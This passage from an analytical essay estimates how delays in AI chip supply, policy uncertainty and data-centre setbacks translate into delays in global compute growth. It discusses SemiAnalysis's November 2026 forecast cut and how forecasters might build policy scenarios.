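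In general, if a share *a* of supply is *d* years late and the stock grows *g* times a year,

loss = a × (1 − 1/g^d)

delay in years = −ln(1 − loss) / ln g

| Share of supply one year late | Loss at 2.5 times a year | Delay | Loss at 3.3 times a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 12 days | 3% | 11 days |
| 10% | 6% | 25 days | 7% | 22 days |
| 25% | 15% | 65 days | 17% | 59 days |
| 50% | 30% | 142 days | 35% | 131 days |

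The growth rate has little effect on the delay. When growth is fast, late chips are a larger loss, but the stock also makes up that loss sooner. The share of supply that runs late matters much more, and a single fab rarely produces as much as a tenth of the world's supply.

If chip production grew 1.65 times a year, Dean's rate, and all of that growth slipped by a year, factories would make 39 per cent fewer chips each year. The computing power sold each year would be only about seven and a half months behind, because engineers would keep improving their designs. This assumes that older fabs can make the improved chips. Dean attributed much of the expected improvement from Nvidia's B200 to Rubin to a newer TSMC process, so a delay to the newest fabs could hold back efficiency too.

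The loss also depends on whether designers can find the missing component elsewhere. If the supply of advanced logic had been 10 per cent lower in 2025, the four designers could have kept all their wafers by raising their share of the supply from 12 to about 13 per cent, and phone makers would have borne the loss. If the supply of HBM had been 10 per cent lower late that year, the designers would have lost nearly a tenth of their chips, because they were already using almost all of it. Memory makers might have replaced some of the missing HBM by converting ordinary DRAM lines, which would have left less DRAM for other buyers.

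This arithmetic applies to the unsold H20s of 2025. If Nvidia had made about 650,000 H200s with the packaging capacity it used for those H20s, and had found enough HBM, the compute stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 3 per cent larger, which is less than two weeks of growth.

Gulen and Ion's estimate for ordinary companies roughly suggests that a brief period of more general uncertainty would delay the growth of compute only slightly, but that the delay would grow if the uncertainty lasted. Suppose a doubling of policy uncertainty cut one year's investment in chip capacity by their 8.7 per cent. If production would otherwise have grown by a factor of 1.65, the following year's output would be 3.4 per cent lower and the compute stock about 2 per cent lower, a delay of roughly eight days. If the cut recurred every year, production would grow by a factor of 1.59 a year. After five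 years, factories would be making 16 per cent fewer chips than they otherwise would, and the computing power sold each year would be about 80 days behind.

Ordinary delays in installing chips are about as large as delays in supplying them. Josh You estimated that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips take a quarter of a year to go from sale to operation, and 12 million if they take half a year. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. If every data centre did the same, the gain would more than cancel a 22-day delay in chip supply.

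### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips far more than any of these examples would justify. Its previous forecast was only 11 days old, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026).

| Year | New forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% |
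| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% |

The old forecast for 2030 was $1.53 trillion, as TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%* reports.

SemiAnalysis gave most weight to two causes other than chip policy. The leading labs' revenue had grown more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, and lenders and shareholders had become more cautious about AI infrastructure, especially projects without the backing of a big cloud company.

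The third cause was political. SemiAnalysis expects the outcome of the American midterm elections to delay 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that owners had planned to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) adds that regulatory setbacks further reduce the capacity expected in 2028. Dean estimates that each H100-equivalent will use 550 watts in 2027. At that rate, 5.8 gigawatts could run about 10.5 million of them, or about a tenth of the stock he forecast for the end of that year.

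So policy on data centres may already be having about as large an effect as in the example where a tenth of supply runs late. The loss could be shorter, though, because the chips can go to another site if it has power, and a data centre takes less time to build than a fab.

Most of the cut reflects lower prices. SemiAnalysis now expects spending in 2030 to be 40 per cent below its old forecast, but the total area of AI chips to be only 15 per cent below. Spending per unit of area would then be about 29 per cent lower, partly because HBM is cheaper. TSMC, which sells wafers, would lose much less than Nvidia, whose forecast data-centre chip revenue for 2030 fell by 66 per cent. SemiAnalysis still expects chip area to grow by 80 per cent in 2028 and 57 per cent in 2029.

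At the 2029 growth rate, a 15 per cent shortfall in chip area equals a delay of about four months. This is longer than the 80 days in the example of lasting policy uncertainty, and it comes mainly from doubts about revenue and finance. It would also make a late fab less harmful, because a lack of chips doesn't limit the compute stock if nobody could afford to install them.

Demand had looked very different in the spring, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an estimate that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it three- to fourfold. If that gap persists, AI companies will lose customers when a fab is late. But some of the delayed chips would have had no buyer at the expected price if SemiAnalysis is right about revenue and financing.

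### Putting policy into a forecast

Forecasts a few quarters ahead have been accurate without accounting for chip policy. Over that period, companies mostly finish projects they have already started. Epoch AI expected the largest cloud companies to spend $155.1 billion on capex in the first quarter of 2026, and they spent $156.1 billion. SemiAnalysis said in June that its forecast of the data centres that big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months.

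Forecast errors grow quickly after 2026. If the compute stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, it would be three times as large by the end of 2030 if it grew 3.3 times a year than if it grew 2.5 times a year. Many past forecasts were also too low. In *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, Bajarin (2026) recalls a 2022 forecast that the chip market would reach $1 trillion in 2030, which he considers four years too late. He thinks the largest misses came from underestimating how fast the parts around the AI processor would have to grow with it.

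Everyday policy risk hardly widens the forecast range when other errors are that large. Suppose a forecaster's 90 per cent range for the stock in 2030 runs from the central estimate divided by 2.28 to the central estimate multiplied by 2.28. Adding an independent policy risk with a standard deviation of 10 per cent would raise that factor only to 2.31. Policy risks aren't always independent, because one tariff can make several suppliers change their plans at once, but their combined effect would have to be much larger to widen the range noticeably.

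Rare, severe changes need separate scenarios. A forecaster might give a 70 per cent chance to rules that have no net effect, 25 per cent to rules that make a tenth of supply a year late, and 5 per cent to rules that make half of it a year late. (These odds are invented.) If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, the expected loss is

0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 30% = 3%

The unlikely case contributes as much to the average as the mild one. A single forecast lowered by 3 per cent would not show the 5 per cent chance of falling almost five months behind. A good set of scenarios would also include one where policy speeds up building, for example because chipmakers rush to qualify for a tax credit before it expires.

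Forecasters can easily count the same policy effect twice. An earlier Epoch AI forecast used foundries' expansion plans, among other inputs, to estimate that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Companies make expansion plans with the present rules in mind, so a forecaster who uses those plans should lower the estimate only for possible changes to the rules. Trends in chip sales since 2022 also already include some disruption from changing rules, but they don't yet show the full effect of any fabs postponed in 2025 and 2026, because many of those fabs wouldn't have opened yet anyway.

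A forecaster also has to put each effect in the right year. A ban can stop sales of finished chips within days, as it did with the H20. But TSMC makes the logic for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. A rule adopted in early December 2026 could therefore have little effect on the number of processors that reach packaging before February 2027. If the same rule makes a chipmaker postpone a fab, the loss belongs in the forecasts for late 2028 to 2031.

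Strong chip sales in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of whether today's rules are deterring investment. Tool orders and decisions to equip finished buildings would show a decline in investment earlier, although chipmakers may change both before the machines arrive. A forecaster could lower the expected capacity for 2029 when tool orders fall across several chipmakers at once, and restore it if competitors take the machines those chipmakers gave up.
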